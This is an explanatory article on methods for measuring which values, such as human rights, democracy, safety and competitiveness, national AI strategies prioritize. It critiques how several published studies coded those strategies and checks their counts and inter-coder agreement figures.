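# Measuring which values national AI strategies prioritize

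## What national AI strategies are and how values in them can be measured

A national AI strategy is a government document devoted to artificial intelligence that sets out goals and plans for the whole country. Many governments call theirs an "action plan" or "policy framework". Most strategies cover research, skills, data and the use of AI by companies and public services. Nearly all also state values the government wants to protect or pursue, such as human rights, democracy, safety and economic competitiveness. Researchers who compare strategies try to measure how much weight each government gives to each value.

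Canada usually gets credit for the first national AI strategy, which began as a budget item. The Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposed 125 million Canadian dollars to launch a "Pan-Canadian" strategy, and gave the money to CIFAR, a research institute, to spend on research and talent. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a second phase later added support for businesses and AI standards. China and Finland also published strategies in 2017. The European Union later asked its member states to produce strategies by mid-2019. The collection in Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) has more strategies from 2019 than from any other year.

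Most large economies have since rewritten their first AI strategies or are doing so. Faveri and Bhasin find that these second-generation plans put more weight on access to computing power, national control of data, and safety frameworks. The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025 together with three executive orders. Canada followed in June 2026 with "AI for All". Its main targets are 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

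Usually one ministry leads the drafting and others contribute, because AI touches so many areas of policy. A few governments have adopted strategies that outside organisations wrote. Canada's 2026 text drew on a 28-member task force and more than 11,000 public submissions. Strategies also have several kinds of readers. For *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) interviewed seven human rights defenders and experts in AI governance. Interviewees from civil society wanted a list of commitments they could hold the government to, while those from the private sector looked for signs of coming regulation and funding. Some interviewees added that strategies were beginning to shape international norms, which makes foreign governments readers too. A minister writing for all these readers has reasons to mention human rights whether or not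 they will carry much weight in decisions about money or law.

### How many there are

By the end of 2025, Faveri and Bhasin had found 95 published national AI strategies, 30 in progress and 5 that governments had called for but not begun. They checked 205 countries, including some that are not members of the United Nations, and counted only documents that were "strictly about AI" and covered the entire country. This excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for one sector, such as the Canadian defence department's AI strategy.

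Nine months later, the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) put the number at "over 60 countries", without defining what it counted. Both figures can be correct, since 95 is over 60, but a reader who took 60 as the total would miss about a third of the strategies.

Counts of national AI strategies differ partly because definitions do. Bradley and colleagues required a strategy to be officially adopted by a government, though not funded, and to contain coordinated policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs. They also noted that some governments use the word "strategy" for a website or a spending allocation. Canada's 2017 announcement was close to a spending allocation, so a researcher who requires a full document might well exclude it, even though it is widely called the first national AI strategy.

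Some of the remaining differences between counts come from judgements about individual countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), places Mexico and South Africa among the countries still developing a strategy, while Faveri and Bhasin count both as having published one. Counts can also differ within a single study. The appendix to Faveri and Bhasin's paper lists 93 countries with a strategy and 32 with one in progress, and both numbers differ by two from those in the main text.

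The choice of which documents to count can change the results before any coding begins, because most findings are proportions. If 40 strategies mention democracy, that is two thirds of 60 strategies but 42% of 95. The documents that a researcher cannot obtain or read may also differ from the rest, so leaving them out can skew the results.

### Goals, principles, instruments and budgets

A value can appear in a strategy as a goal, a principle, an instrument or a budget, and the form is a good indication of how committed the government is to it. A goal is something the government wants to bring about. A principle is a standard that should hold while the government pursues its goals. An instrument is a means of achieving those goals, such as a law, programme, agency or tax credit. A budget is money allocated to an instrument.

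Canada's 2026 plan, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, has examples of nearly every combination.

| Value | Goal | Principle | Instrument | Budget (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Protect Canadians' rights | Technology and human dignity should advance together | A privacy law that enshrines a fundamental right to privacy | None stated |
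| Democracy | Protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation | AI should be in line with democratic principles | Legal tools against deepfakes | None stated |
| Safety | Protect Canadians from the harms of AI | Safety comes first, grounded in law | A certification scheme for trustworthy AI products | 50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Competitiveness | 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 | Regulation should not smother innovation | Federal purchasing from Canadian AI firms | 500 million for a growth fund, 700 million for computing power for smaller firms |

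A government could fill the empty rights cell by funding inspectors at the privacy regulator, and the empty democracy cell by funding a team at the elections authority.

The four values look equal when listed as principles, but competitiveness receives 1.2 billion dollars from two programmes alone, while safety receives 50 million and the other two receive nothing. Neither the list of principles nor the budgets should settle which values have priority. Comparing budgets will always overstate the priority of values that governments pursue by spending, because a privacy statute can bind every company in the country at little cost to the treasury, whereas a growth fund works almost entirely through spending.

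Researchers categorize the contents of national AI strategies in different ways. Faveri and Bhasin sort them into goals, approaches and principles, with instruments and spending together under "approaches". Human rights appear twice in their scheme, once in governments' statements of their ambition to lead in AI and again as part of the principle of ethical use. They list "Fund Research" as a principle, which many readers would not expect. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines 15 to 20 strategies for mismatches between the objectives that governments state and the instruments that they list.

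The distinction also helps explain why a strategy can mention a value often and still disappoint people who care about it. Canada's strategy repeatedly mentions safety, but on the day of its release, Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, reported that it lacked details on safety. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, found the whole document short on timelines and details. Bradley and colleagues found that national strategies commonly lack clear goals and indicators of success, and that their passages on protecting rights were much vaguer than the rest of the text.

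### Turning a strategy into data

Content analysis is the general term for turning text into data by fixed rules, so that a second person who applies the same rules to the same text should get the same result. The researcher first chooses the documents, deciding what counts as a strategy, how to handle translations, and whether an updated strategy replaces the old one or is included alongside it.

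The next step is to write a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each. A good entry for "democracy" would state whether elections, public consultation, and passing references to "democratic countries" count. Some researchers write the codebook in advance, for example from a list of rights in a treaty. Others read the strategies first and build categories from what they find, as Faveri and Bhasin did before they coded 74 national strategies. A codebook fixed in advance makes studies easier to compare but can miss what governments are writing about. One built from the documents fits them better, but another reader might have built a different one.

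Coders then read the documents and assign the categories. They have to decide whether to code each sentence, each paragraph or the whole document, and how far to interpret the wording. Coding for underlying meaning will catch a paragraph on discrimination in hiring that a coder looking only for the phrase "human rights" will miss, but coders will disagree with each other more often.

The next step is to check how much coders disagree. Two or more coders work independently on the same text, and the researcher calculates how often they agree after allowing for chance, which matters a great deal for rare categories. Suppose two coders read the same 100 paragraphs, each marks 10 as being about democracy, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each marked 10 paragraphs at random would agree on about 82, mostly because both left them blank. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two coders,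 divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Of the 15 paragraphs that at least one coder marked, both marked only 5, which is too little agreement to support a ranking of countries. The usual remedy is to sharpen the definition in the codebook and code the text again.

Only then does the researcher count, and there are several things to count. Here is an invented passage, written for this purpose and taken from no real strategy:

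> AI in our country will respect human rights. Human rights are the foundation of trust, and we will put human rights first. Our companies must compete with the best in the world, so we will support start-ups, attract investors, train engineers and make it easier for firms of every size to adopt AI. By June 2027 the Ministry of Health will spend 40 million dollars on a new AI safety institute.

Presence is 1 if a value appears anywhere in the text and 0 otherwise. Frequency is the number of times the value appears, counted here as occurrences in the passage of "human rights", "safety", or a word beginning with "compet" or "democra". Share is the proportion of the passage's 71 words that are in sentences about the value. Specificity is how much checkable detail the text gives about the value, scored here with one point each for a responsible body, a sum of money and a deadline.

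| Value | Presence | Frequency | Share of text | Specificity (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 1 | 3 | 31% | 0 |
| Democracy | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| Competitiveness | 1 | 1 | 44% | 0 |

Human rights rank first by frequency, competitiveness by share, and safety by specificity, while all three tie on presence. Each score follows correctly from its rule. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about whether governments put rights or growth first, even if their researchers read the same documents and interpreted every sentence the same way.

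Each measure also has a weakness. Presence counts a single clause the same as a whole chapter, and once nearly every strategy mentions ethics, a 1 for ethics no longer distinguishes countries. Raw frequency tends to be higher for long documents, so careful researchers divide by length. Share depends on how the coder handles a sentence that covers two values, a problem the invented passage avoids only because each of its sentences covers one. Specificity comes closest to what a citizen would want to know, but it requires the most judgement and is the hardest to automate.

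### Why salience is not priority

All of these measures except specificity capture salience, which is how often or how prominently a subject appears. Salience differs from priority, which is the weight a government gives one value relative to others. Priority shows most clearly when two values conflict and the government has to choose between them. Strategies seldom describe such conflicts, because drafters prefer to write that trust and growth go together.

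In its 2026 AI strategy, the Government of Canada calls trust "the north star of this strategy" but treats trust and safety largely as conditions for economic growth. It notes that few Canadian businesses use AI and that the country ranks 42nd of 47 in a survey of trust in AI systems, and it argues that people will not adopt tools they fear. A word count would put trust near the top of the strategy's values but would miss this reasoning. A government may sincerely hold this view and still be unlikely to choose safety where it would slow adoption.

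The absence of a value from a strategy is just as hard to interpret. Few strategies include national security as a goal, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that this may be because governments write separate security strategies. Bradley and colleagues similarly suggest that drafters in European countries may have left out human rights because they thought signing up to EU documents already covered them. They also warn that some governments with little intention of protecting rights may include human rights language to make a strategy look legitimate.

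A measure of what governments say in their AI strategies has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. If a researcher counts the word "ethical" and calls the resulting score "commitment to human rights", the score lacks construct validity, however carefully the coders worked. Ways to check construct validity include comparing the score with a close reading by experts or with a second measure of the same value.

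The other question is whether what governments say predicts what they do. Testing this, known as predictive validity, requires an outcome from outside the text. Here that outcome is regulatory action, meaning a binding rule, a funded enforcement body or an enforcement decision, not another guideline or promise. Stanford HAI warns that its own map of strategies should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

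Even a perfect record of what ministers promised in 2019 might not help predict the laws of 2025. A crude count might predict those laws rather well for a reason unrelated to values, for instance because rich countries with large civil services both write longer strategies and pass more legislation. A close match between a strategy and the law also would not show that the strategy came first. According to Stanford HAI, Malta updated its strategy to align with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that was already in force, so a researcher would find that the new text closely matches the rules that apply there.

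## Studies that code strategies by hand

Samar Fatima, Kevin Desouza and Gregory Dawson published an early model for hand coding in 2020, which Fatima reprinted in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Affordances for the Public Sector*. They started from an international list of 50 countries that had a national AI plan or were preparing one. They dropped the unfinished plans and added Qatar's after searching for plans the list had missed. This left 34 plans that existed by 31 January 2020, ranging from 5 to 183 pages and totaling more than 1,700. For the Netherlands, they used an English summary.

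The researchers built the codebook by marking up five plans, listing the subjects they found, and adding to the list as they read on. They merged the resulting 122 codes into 37 under six themes: public services, industries, data, algorithms, capacity development and governance. Then they counted how many plans discussed each subject. All 34 discussed regulation, 31 privacy, 27 the risks of AI, 24 social and economic inequality, and 23 whether people can understand how an algorithm reaches its results. Ethics and bias appeared in 18 plans each. Defence and national security, as a function of government, appeared in 9. None of the 37 codes covers human rights or democracy, so the study doesn't show how many governments mentioned either.

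The perfect score for regulation comes from a lenient coding rule. The evidence for France includes a passage that advises certain sectors to find out early which regulations apply to them but doesn't commit the government to anything.

Some of the 34 documents also seem to have come from outside government. In the passage Fatima quotes from Belgium's plan, the writers introduce themselves as leaders from universities, start-ups, companies and public institutions. The British text, from 2018, includes statements about what the government "must" do about inequality. Codes from documents like these show what advisers wanted, and ministers may have disagreed.

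### From counts to country profiles

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) used almost the same list of subjects to group countries in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They described their sample as the 34 countries that had published a national strategy, but Faveri and Bhasin count 68 by the end of 2022.

The researchers rated each country on six aspects of its plan by recording which components were present. For "algorithmic management", for example, the components were ethics, bias, transparency and trust. Clustering the countries on this aspect produced three typical profiles: one with all four components, one with only bias and transparency, and one with none. They put each country in the group whose profile it most resembled. The United States was rated high on all six aspects, and Canada was rated low on all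 of them.

A high rating means that a plan covers many subjects, but it does not show which subject comes first. A government that mentions every subject has not stated a priority. Denford and colleagues make a related point by comparing the American plan to a restaurant with a long menu, where not every dish is necessarily good.

Low ratings are also easy to misread. Denford and colleagues speculate that countries with little about data in their plans, including Canada, are less mature in AI. But Canada's 2017 strategy was a funding programme for research and talent, so its drafters had little reason to discuss data exchange or the use of AI in farming. Governments that write long, comprehensive documents tend to get higher presence ratings.

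The clusters also led the researchers to a mistake about individual countries. They report that no country planned to use AI for tourism or defence, and that no plan included business model innovation. Fatima and colleagues had found six plans that named tourism as a target industry, six that named defence, and eleven that called for new business models in public agencies. The mistake probably arose because each cluster's typical profile leaves out anything that only a minority of its members mention, so a subject found in 6 of 34 plans can be missing from all three profiles.

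Denford and colleagues then correlated each country's closeness to the profiles with its scores on the Global AI Index, which combines 111 indicators of national AI performance. Countries that wrote most about ethics, bias, transparency and trust in their plans tended to score worse on "operating environment", which covers regulation and public opinion about AI. The researchers suggest that governments write more about these subjects where citizens are uneasy. If so, a long passage on ethics may reflect public discontent more than the government's own values.

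The correlations support this only weakly. Six aspects, three profiles and seven parts of the index allow 126 comparisons, and about six of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance. One part of the index also measures government strategy, so the outcome partly overlaps with what is supposed to explain it.

### Seventy-four strategies

Faveri and Bhasin coded more than twice as many documents. Their scan of 205 countries found 95 published strategies. They excluded 11 that were not in English and 10, according to their appendix, that they could not obtain, which leaves 74.

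It is less clear whether the 74 are countries or documents. Faveri and Bhasin write that they counted each updated strategy separately, but the subtraction that gives 74 leaves no room for updates. Their appendix also marks 20 strategies as written in another language, whereas the main text excludes 11. If the appendix is right, 63 countries had an English text available, and the other 11 documents would have to be updates. "23 of 74" could therefore mean 23 countries, or 23 documents from fewer countries. Canada, for example, may be counted twice because it has strategies from 2017 and 2022.

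The language rule also affects regions unequally. The appendix marks six of the nine Latin American strategies as Spanish-language: those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. It marks Czechia's strategy as Czech-language, though Fatima and colleagues had quoted an English version six years earlier.

After building a codebook from the strategies, Faveri and Bhasin reread every strategy and copied each matching passage into a spreadsheet beside its code. The research support entry for Spain's 2024 strategy includes a sentence on collaboration between public and private researchers and another on new university courses. They then replaced each entry with a 1 and each blank with a 0.

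The codebook has 22 broad codes and 62 specific ones under them. It lists the codes without defining them, so another team would have to guess how to tell "Human-centric" from "Respects Human Dignity."

| Code | Where it sits | Strategies, of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
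| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Build capacity through research and development | Goal | 56 | 76% |
| Build capacity through skills | Goal | 49 | 66% |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 | At most 46% |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 | At most 46% |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 | At most 39% |
| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 | At most 39% |
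| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged on economic goals and ethical language but differ on the commitments that would put that language into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without matching action.

The counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. "Ethical AI use" is a broad code that covers ten specific codes, including privacy, transparency, trust and human dignity. If a strategy that mentions any of the ten is also given the broad code, the broad code must appear at least as often as each of them, and some of the gap between 68 for ethics and fewer than 35 for dignity results from how the codes are nested. Fatima and colleagues treated ethics as one narrow code alongside bias and trust, and found it in 53% of plans, compared with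 91% for privacy.

The figure for human rights also needs care, because rights appear in two places in the codebook and the figure covers only one, the ambition to lead in AI. Faveri and Bhasin give no total for the other, the principle of ethical use, so the share of governments that mention human rights anywhere could be far above 31%. It is fair to compare the count of 23 with the counts for other specific goals, such as 49 for skills, and it is still much lower.

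There is no code for democracy, although Faveri and Bhasin describe the Nordic and Baltic governments as sharing an emphasis on it. Safety has three codes, one combined with ethical risk and another with security, and the text gives no total for any of them.

The evidence on change over time is even weaker. Faveri and Bhasin chart the number of strategies with each code by year of publication and report that convergence sped up after 2020. But 18 of the 74 strategies date from 2019 and only 3 from 2017, so a code's count can rise just because more governments published strategies that year. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they avoided yearly percentages because a single strategy would move the 2017 figure by 33 points. They could instead have compared the 35 strategies published by the end of 2020 with the 39 published later, which are enough to show whether the share that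 mention explainability or reliability rose.

### National strategies beside regional ones

Faveri and Bhasin also coded three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and a group of Nordic and Baltic countries, and compared each with the strategies of its members.

The African Union's strategy matched its members' strategies most closely. It omitted only two goals that African governments named, and the main difference in principles was that some governments wanted to attract talent from abroad. The researchers suggest that governments with few AI policy staff used the regional document as a template.

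In the European Union, the Commission and the member states agreed on leadership, skills and the need for regulation. The Commission gave more attention to diversity and inclusion, while the member states named human rights and national security as goals more often. Since the Commission has one document and the coding records only whether a goal is present, presumably neither goal appears in that document. The EU also has its AI Act, so this doesn't show that the Commission cares less about human rights than the member states do.

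The Nordic and Baltic comparison found five shared goals and ten shared approaches, with agreement mostly on ethics and transparency. Faveri and Bhasin interpret the regional strategy as a declaration of values that leaves operational choices to each country.

Two features of the method limit these results. First, many national documents taken together will contain almost every code at least once, so a brief regional text will always seem to leave a lot out. Second, the study identifies the EU's regional strategy as a plan from 2025, but only 5 of the 74 national strategies date from that year. It attributes the European similarities partly to the EU's authority over its members, but most member states cannot have copied a plan that did not yet exist. They may have followed the Commission's 2018 plan, or the Commission may have followed them.

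### When two coders disagree

Faveri and Bhasin report no measure of agreement between coders and do not state how many people did the coding. A second reader could use their spreadsheet of copied passages to check the 1s, but not the 0s, where the first reader may have missed something.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between coders, corrected for chance, and so helps show whether a figure such as 23 of 74 depends on who did the coding. The invented numbers below show two possible results if a second person had coded the same 74 strategies for human rights as a goal.

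| | Same total, different countries | Second coder reads more loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the strategy | 15 | 23 |
| Only the first marks it | 8 | 0 |
| Only the second marks it | 8 | 12 |
| Neither marks it | 43 | 39 |
| First coder's total | 23 | 23 |
| Second coder's total | 23 | 35 |
| Observed agreement | 0.784 | 0.838 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.572 | 0.510 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.67 |

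The chance figure in the first case comes from the totals. If each coder marked 31.1% of the strategies at random, both would mark a given strategy 9.7% of the time (0.311 × 0.311) and both would leave it blank 47.5% of the time (0.689 × 0.689), so they would agree 57.2% of the time. Kappa is then (0.784 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.50.

In this first case, the coders' disagreements don't affect the overall figure, because both would report that 31% of strategies have human rights as a goal. But each coder's list includes eight strategies that the other's doesn't, so anyone using the data to identify which governments care about rights would be wrong about many of them.

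In the second case the coders agree more often and kappa is higher, yet the headline figure moves from 31% to 47%. Kappa alone would not reveal this shift, so a careful study reports kappa for each code along with each coder's total.

Without either number, a reader can still trust large gaps. No plausible difference between coders would close the gap between 71 strategies for research and 23 for human rights. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Human rights are ahead of national security by only eight strategies, and in the example a looser coder could shift a single count by twelve.

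Missing documents add further uncertainty, because only 74 of the 95 strategies were coded. The share of all 95 with human rights as a goal would be 24% if none of the other 21 had it and 46% if all of them did.

Fatima and colleagues checked their coding. Two researchers coded 10 randomly selected plans and gave the same code to 18 of 20 phrases (90%). They didn't correct for chance, but with 37 codes to choose from, two people would rarely pick the same one by accident. The small number of phrases is a bigger weakness. If the 20 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and 20 phrases are too few to test each of the 37 codes. The result also doesn't show how often one researcher coded a passage that the other passed over, an error that would change the counts.

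Azin and Zandhessami had two trained researchers code every document independently, and a third settled the hardest disagreements. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for deciding which objectives, instruments and methods of anticipating the future a government had included. For scoring how strongly a government linked one of these to another, it was 0.72, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Both figures exceed the study's minimum of 0.7. But the 0.78 is a single figure for 30 categories, so agreement on any one of them, such as ethics, could be poor.

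Raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is when nearly every strategy has a code, just as it does when a code is rare. If two coders each mark 68 of 74 strategies for ethics, 64 of them in common, they agree on 89% of the strategies, but kappa is only 0.27. They disagree about which few strategies lack the code, and a researcher would want to know which governments left ethics out.

### A sample of "15-20"

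Azin and Zandhessami took their strategies from an OECD policy database. They excluded advisory documents, a stricter rule than Fatima and colleagues used, and added any action plans and budget papers they found. They sorted objectives into 12 categories, eight from earlier literature and four they identified while reading the documents.

Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, ethical or responsible AI in 85%, social welfare in 55% and national security in 45%. The 12 categories include neither human rights nor democracy.

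The researchers give their final sample size as "15-20", so a reader cannot tell directly how many strategies each percentage is based on. The paper lists 20. With 20 strategies, each one counts for five percentage points, and every share the researchers report for an objective is a multiple of five. No other size between 15 and 20 fits all the shares. For example, 90% would require 13.5 strategies out of 15, or 17.1 out of 19. The sample was therefore almost certainly 20, unless the researchers rounded to the nearest five points, in which case 14 out of 15 would also appear as 95%.

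Uncertainty about whether the sample has 15 or 20 strategies makes little difference for competitiveness, because almost every government mentions it. It matters more for values that about half of the strategies mention. National security at 45% means 9 of 20 strategies, but 9 of 15 would be 60%, a majority.

Converting percentages back into numbers of strategies also shows how small some differences are. Competitiveness is ten percentage points ahead of ethics, a difference of two strategies (19 against 17) that could disappear if one coder judged two documents differently.

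Azin and Zandhessami describe a third wave of strategies, from 2021 to 2025, in which governments balanced economic aims with ethical and social ones. Their list includes only three strategies from this period, those of Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. All three date from 2021, the newest from September, which weakens the claim about change over time.

They do improve on presence coding by also grading how fully each government developed an objective, based on its prominence in the text, the detail of the plans for it and the resources behind it. Economic objectives scored highest. Ethical objectives were common but often had little detail behind them, which the researchers connect with ethics washing, as Faveri and Bhasin do. Grading comes closer to measuring priority than counting mentions does, but because the grades depend partly on money, they share the bias of budget comparisons.

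### Efficiency and transparency before democracy and dignity

Hjaltalin and Sigurdarson (2024) studied 28 national strategies to learn what governments wanted from AI inside their own administrations and which kinds of values they appealed to. They drew on the theory of public value, which concerns the benefits that public agencies create for citizens, as distinct from profit for shareholders. They looked for discourses instead of counting codes. A discourse is a recurring way of presenting a subject that makes some uses of it seem natural and leaves others out of view.

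The strategies describe three benefits of AI. It can improve internal administration, for instance by allocating resources better. It can also improve the services that citizens receive and empower people through information, though the strategies mostly present this empowerment as a better experience of public services. They focus mainly on efficiency and service delivery, and give little attention to citizens' engagement with government or to using AI to develop policy.

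This evidence covers one part of a strategy. A government may want efficient tax offices and still put rights first in the rules it makes for companies. The result is more useful as a sign of how narrowly governments treat citizens in this context, as people who receive services and seldom as people who might have a say in whether an agency should use AI.

Viscusi, Rusu and Florin (2020), in *Public strategies for artificial intelligence*, compared three sets of values: the fundamental values of governments and institutions, the values commonly associated with AI, and the values found in AI strategies. Wright (2021), in *Public Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the results for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The fundamental values did not match those in the strategies. Governments named privacy, efficiency and transparency more readily than democracy, and mentioned transparency,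 privacy and responsibility more often than human dignity. They also identified fewer risks than values, which left it unclear what problem each value was meant to solve.

The values governments name most often are largely instrumental, meaning people want them mainly for what they make possible. Transparency helps citizens challenge a decision, and efficiency frees money for other purposes. Democracy and dignity are closer to ends in themselves. Faveri and Bhasin's count fits this pattern, with dignity in fewer than half of the strategies and ethical use in 92%.

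Wright asks whether governments include values in their strategies as a token gesture, but part of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation. A ministry can ask a supplier for a benefits system that protects privacy or explains its results, and an inspector can test whether it does, whereas nobody can specify democracy in the same way. Drafters who want to instruct engineers and officials will therefore write about privacy and transparency even if they value democracy more. Drafters may also think dignity and democracy are too secure in the national constitution to need repeating.

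These explanations would not justify every omission. AI can affect democracy directly, for example through fabricated videos of candidates, and a government can respond with election rules that have little to do with how engineers design a system. Regardless of what the constitution provides, a strategy that covers privacy in detail but omits elections has a gap.

Hand coding could detect that gap only if the codebook has a code for the subject, and none of the three largest sets of codes described here has one for democracy. Researchers built these sets largely from what governments had written, so a subject that governments rarely raise is likely to have no code. A codebook fixed in advance avoids the problem, and researchers who check strategies against human rights standards use one.

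Coding by category also misses how a text persuades. Castello-Molina and Fieseler (2026) observe that earlier research on national AI strategies examined their values and principles but paid less attention to how the strategies promote urgency and action. An opening chapter on a race against foreign rivals can influence how readers interpret the rest of a strategy, and no code in these studies records that.

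## Reviews that check strategies against human rights and democracy

Some researchers assess how far each strategy or government meets an outside standard, such as a human rights treaty or a set of democratic principles. This lets them notice rights that no government mentions, which a codebook drawn from the strategies would leave out.

Checking strategies against an outside standard creates two problems. The people who choose the standard usually want governments to meet it. A government may share the concern behind a right without using the word "right", so the reviewer has to decide whether that counts.

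### Human rights treaties as the standard

Bradley and colleagues took their standard from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. They worked at Global Partners Digital, an organisation concerned with human rights online, and at Stanford University. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the review.

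The first of two editions, published in April 2020, covers the strategies of 30 states and two regions (the European Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries). The second, from April 2021, covers strategies that more than 30 states and the same two regions had adopted by the start of March 2021. The reviewers could not obtain authoritative English translations of four others, from Poland, Cyprus, Latvia and Indonesia.

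A majority of the 32 strategies mentioned human rights, but most did so only in passing or to affirm a general commitment. The reviewers do not give the exact number. A majority is compatible with Faveri and Bhasin's 23 of 74, which counts only strategies that make human rights a goal. Governments that wrote more about rights usually did so in a section on ethics and paid far less attention to them elsewhere.

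Most of the countries that mentioned human rights were in Europe. The three South American governments with a strategy at the time, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, all stressed respect for human rights throughout. Faveri and Bhasin's count probably excludes all three because of its language rule. Governments in East and Southeast Asia did not use the human rights framework, and some wrote about ethics or "human-centric" AI instead. Mauritius, the only African country with a comprehensive strategy, barely mentioned rights.

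### Which rights governments name

Bradley and colleagues also recorded which particular rights each government mentioned.

| Right | Countries, 2020 edition | Countries, 2021 edition | Who they were in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 15 | 15 | Australia, Belgium, China, Czechia, Germany, India, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Qatar, South Korea, Spain |
| Equality and non-discrimination | 11, plus the EU | 13, plus the EU | Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Serbia, Spain |
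| An effective remedy | 4 | 4 | Australia, Denmark, Malta, the Netherlands |
| Freedom of thought, expression and access to information | 3 | 3 | France, the Netherlands, Russia |
| Work | 2 | 2 | France, Russia |

The total for privacy stayed at 15, but the list behind it changed: Spain joined and the United States dropped out.

For Australia and Malta, the reviewers used separate ethics documents that the strategies refer to. This matters most for the right to an effective remedy, which lets victims of a violation have it put right, because Australia and Malta are half of the countries listed for that right. Australia's entry is based on a principle about holding humans responsible, which is weaker than a right to redress.

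The number of rows in which a country appears is a poor guide to how seriously its government takes rights. The Netherlands appears in four rows. Denmark, whose strategy the reviewers praise above almost all others, appears in only two, as does Russia. Russia is listed under freedom of thought and expression, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 20 points out of 100 at the time. China, which scored 11, is listed under privacy. Bradley and colleagues warn that mentioning privacy does not amount to a human rights approach.

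The reviewers list only France and Russia under the right to work. Many governments wrote whole sections about AI and jobs, some with fairly specific retraining plans, but they almost never presented the subject as a matter of rights. The reviewers criticize this because they think governments that leave out the rights framework tend to leave out the risks as well. Finland's first strategy, for example, mentions predictions of fewer jobs and less certain earnings, then dismisses them in the next sentence without evidence. Finnish officials discussed such risks more openly in later reports.

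The criticism is fair to Finland but less fair to governments with good retraining plans. A worker who loses a job to AI will probably care more about retraining than about whether the ministry called it a right. A table of named rights will understate what these governments intend to do.

The table also has no row for the right to vote or take part in government, presumably because no government named it. The Universal Declaration and the covenant on civil and political rights both include this right.

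### Detailed about research, vague about rights

Almost every government wrote that it wanted to prevent AI from doing harm, but very few explained how. Their strategies were often more specific about which kinds of research the government would fund and how it would develop talent. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) reprinted the table of rights from the first edition and described the contrast as one between rights and economic competitiveness. This goes a little further than the first edition, which gave research investment and talent as its examples. A government might want those for reasons other than competitiveness.

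Denmark was the main exception. Its strategy sets out six principles: self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. Dignity, for instance, means that AI should not harm people or disrupt human rights or democratic processes. The government also committed to setting up a data ethics council, clarifying who is legally responsible for AI, and improving the ethical use of data in business. It is much easier to check later whether the council exists than whether the government has kept a promise to respect dignity.

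India's strategy contains detailed commitments on privacy but none on algorithmic bias, though its drafters acknowledged that risk.

Specific commitments can also be modest. Bradley and colleagues cite a passage from the Dutch strategy as an example of good practice. It lists three research projects: one by the government's scientific council on how AI affects public values, one at Utrecht University on five cases of algorithmic decision-making, and one at Tilburg University on facial recognition and privacy, due by the end of 2019. The passage names the body responsible for each project and gives one deadline, so it would do well on a test of specificity, but it commits the government only to research.

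Even a specific promise may come to nothing. The first edition has a short section on words and practice, based on the reviewers' interviews with experts. Without clear commitments, incentives or institutions, Bradley and colleagues argue there, even the strongest language on human rights "will only be words". The second edition keeps the heading, but the text beneath it repeats the paragraphs on Denmark and India, apparently by mistake. (The argument survives in that edition's summary.)

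Both editions add that some governments whose strategies mention human rights have drawn international criticism for violating them, for example through surveillance. The reviewers do not name these governments or compare the strategies with later laws, so they give a reason to doubt what the strategies say about human rights but do not test whether it predicts what governments do.

### Rights, ethics and "human-centric" AI

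Many governments wrote about ethics instead of human rights, though the two overlap. Bradley and colleagues cite Harvard researchers who found eight recurring themes in statements of AI principles. These include privacy and non-discrimination, which are also human rights, and human control of technology and professional responsibility, whose connection to human rights is less clear. Someone who prefers ethics can therefore argue that the rights framework is too narrow to cover all of AI's effects on people and societies.

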